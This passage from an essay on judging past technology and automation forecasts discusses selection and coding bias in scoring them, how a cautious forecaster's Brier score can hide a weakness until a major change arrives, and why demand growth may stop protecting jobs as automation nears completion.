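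Luu's account of why people failed is more useful than the percentages. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Hinton was similarly right, roughly, about a technical trend but wrong about what people would do with it. Luu found that accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply and studied their own errors, but Luu picked those forecasters from memory, which favours people with memorable successes. Knowledge also wasn't enough to make the car executives' forecasts accurate. They understood driverless technology better than almost anyone, but had a product to sell.

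### Why the cases can't settle the question

Anyone who codes the forecasts now already knows how they turned out, and small coding decisions can change the result. Frey and Osborne's ranking counts above as treating a job as one task, because they asked whether a machine could do the whole occupation. But they also described each occupation with nine separate ratings. Moving their ranking to the other row would give two out of two correct for "many tasks" and none out of two for "one task". A fairer test would use coders who didn't know the outcomes.

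The results depend just as much on which forecasts were chosen. The 2016 survey alone could have filled another 30 rows, and most of the table would then consist of forecasts from one group of researchers.

The larger problem is that many of the verdicts have the same cause. Between 2013 and 2022, employers adopted AI slowly, productivity grew slowly and the US economy was recovering from a deep recession. Anyone who predicted that employment would hold up was right, whatever their reasons, so their successes are not independent evidence of good reasoning.

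### How "things change slowly" can fail

Betting against dramatic change can produce an almost perfect record. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme views. In one, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. Luu points out that this method cannot predict a big change until the change is already very likely.

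A Brier score can hide the weakness for years. Suppose that each year two forecasters give the probability of some major change, which finally comes in the tenth year. The cautious one always says 2 per cent and the other always says 10 per cent. After nine quiet years their scores are 0.0004 and 0.01, so the cautious forecaster looks 25 times better. After the tenth year the scores are

$$\frac{9(0.02)^2+(0.98)^2}{10}\approx 0.096 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{9(0.10)^2+(0.90)^2}{10}=0.090.$$

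One bad year has wiped out the whole lead.

A long period of stable employment might also end because demand may not keep up with automation. If machines do half of the work in an occupation, each worker can produce twice as much, and employment holds steady only if customers buy twice as much. If machines do 90 per cent, customers have to buy ten times as much, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. Lower prices can plausibly double demand for scans or rides, but few products could sell a hundred times as much. Rising demand could therefore protect jobs early on but not when automation is nearly complete, and early employment figures would look the same whether or not that was going to happen.
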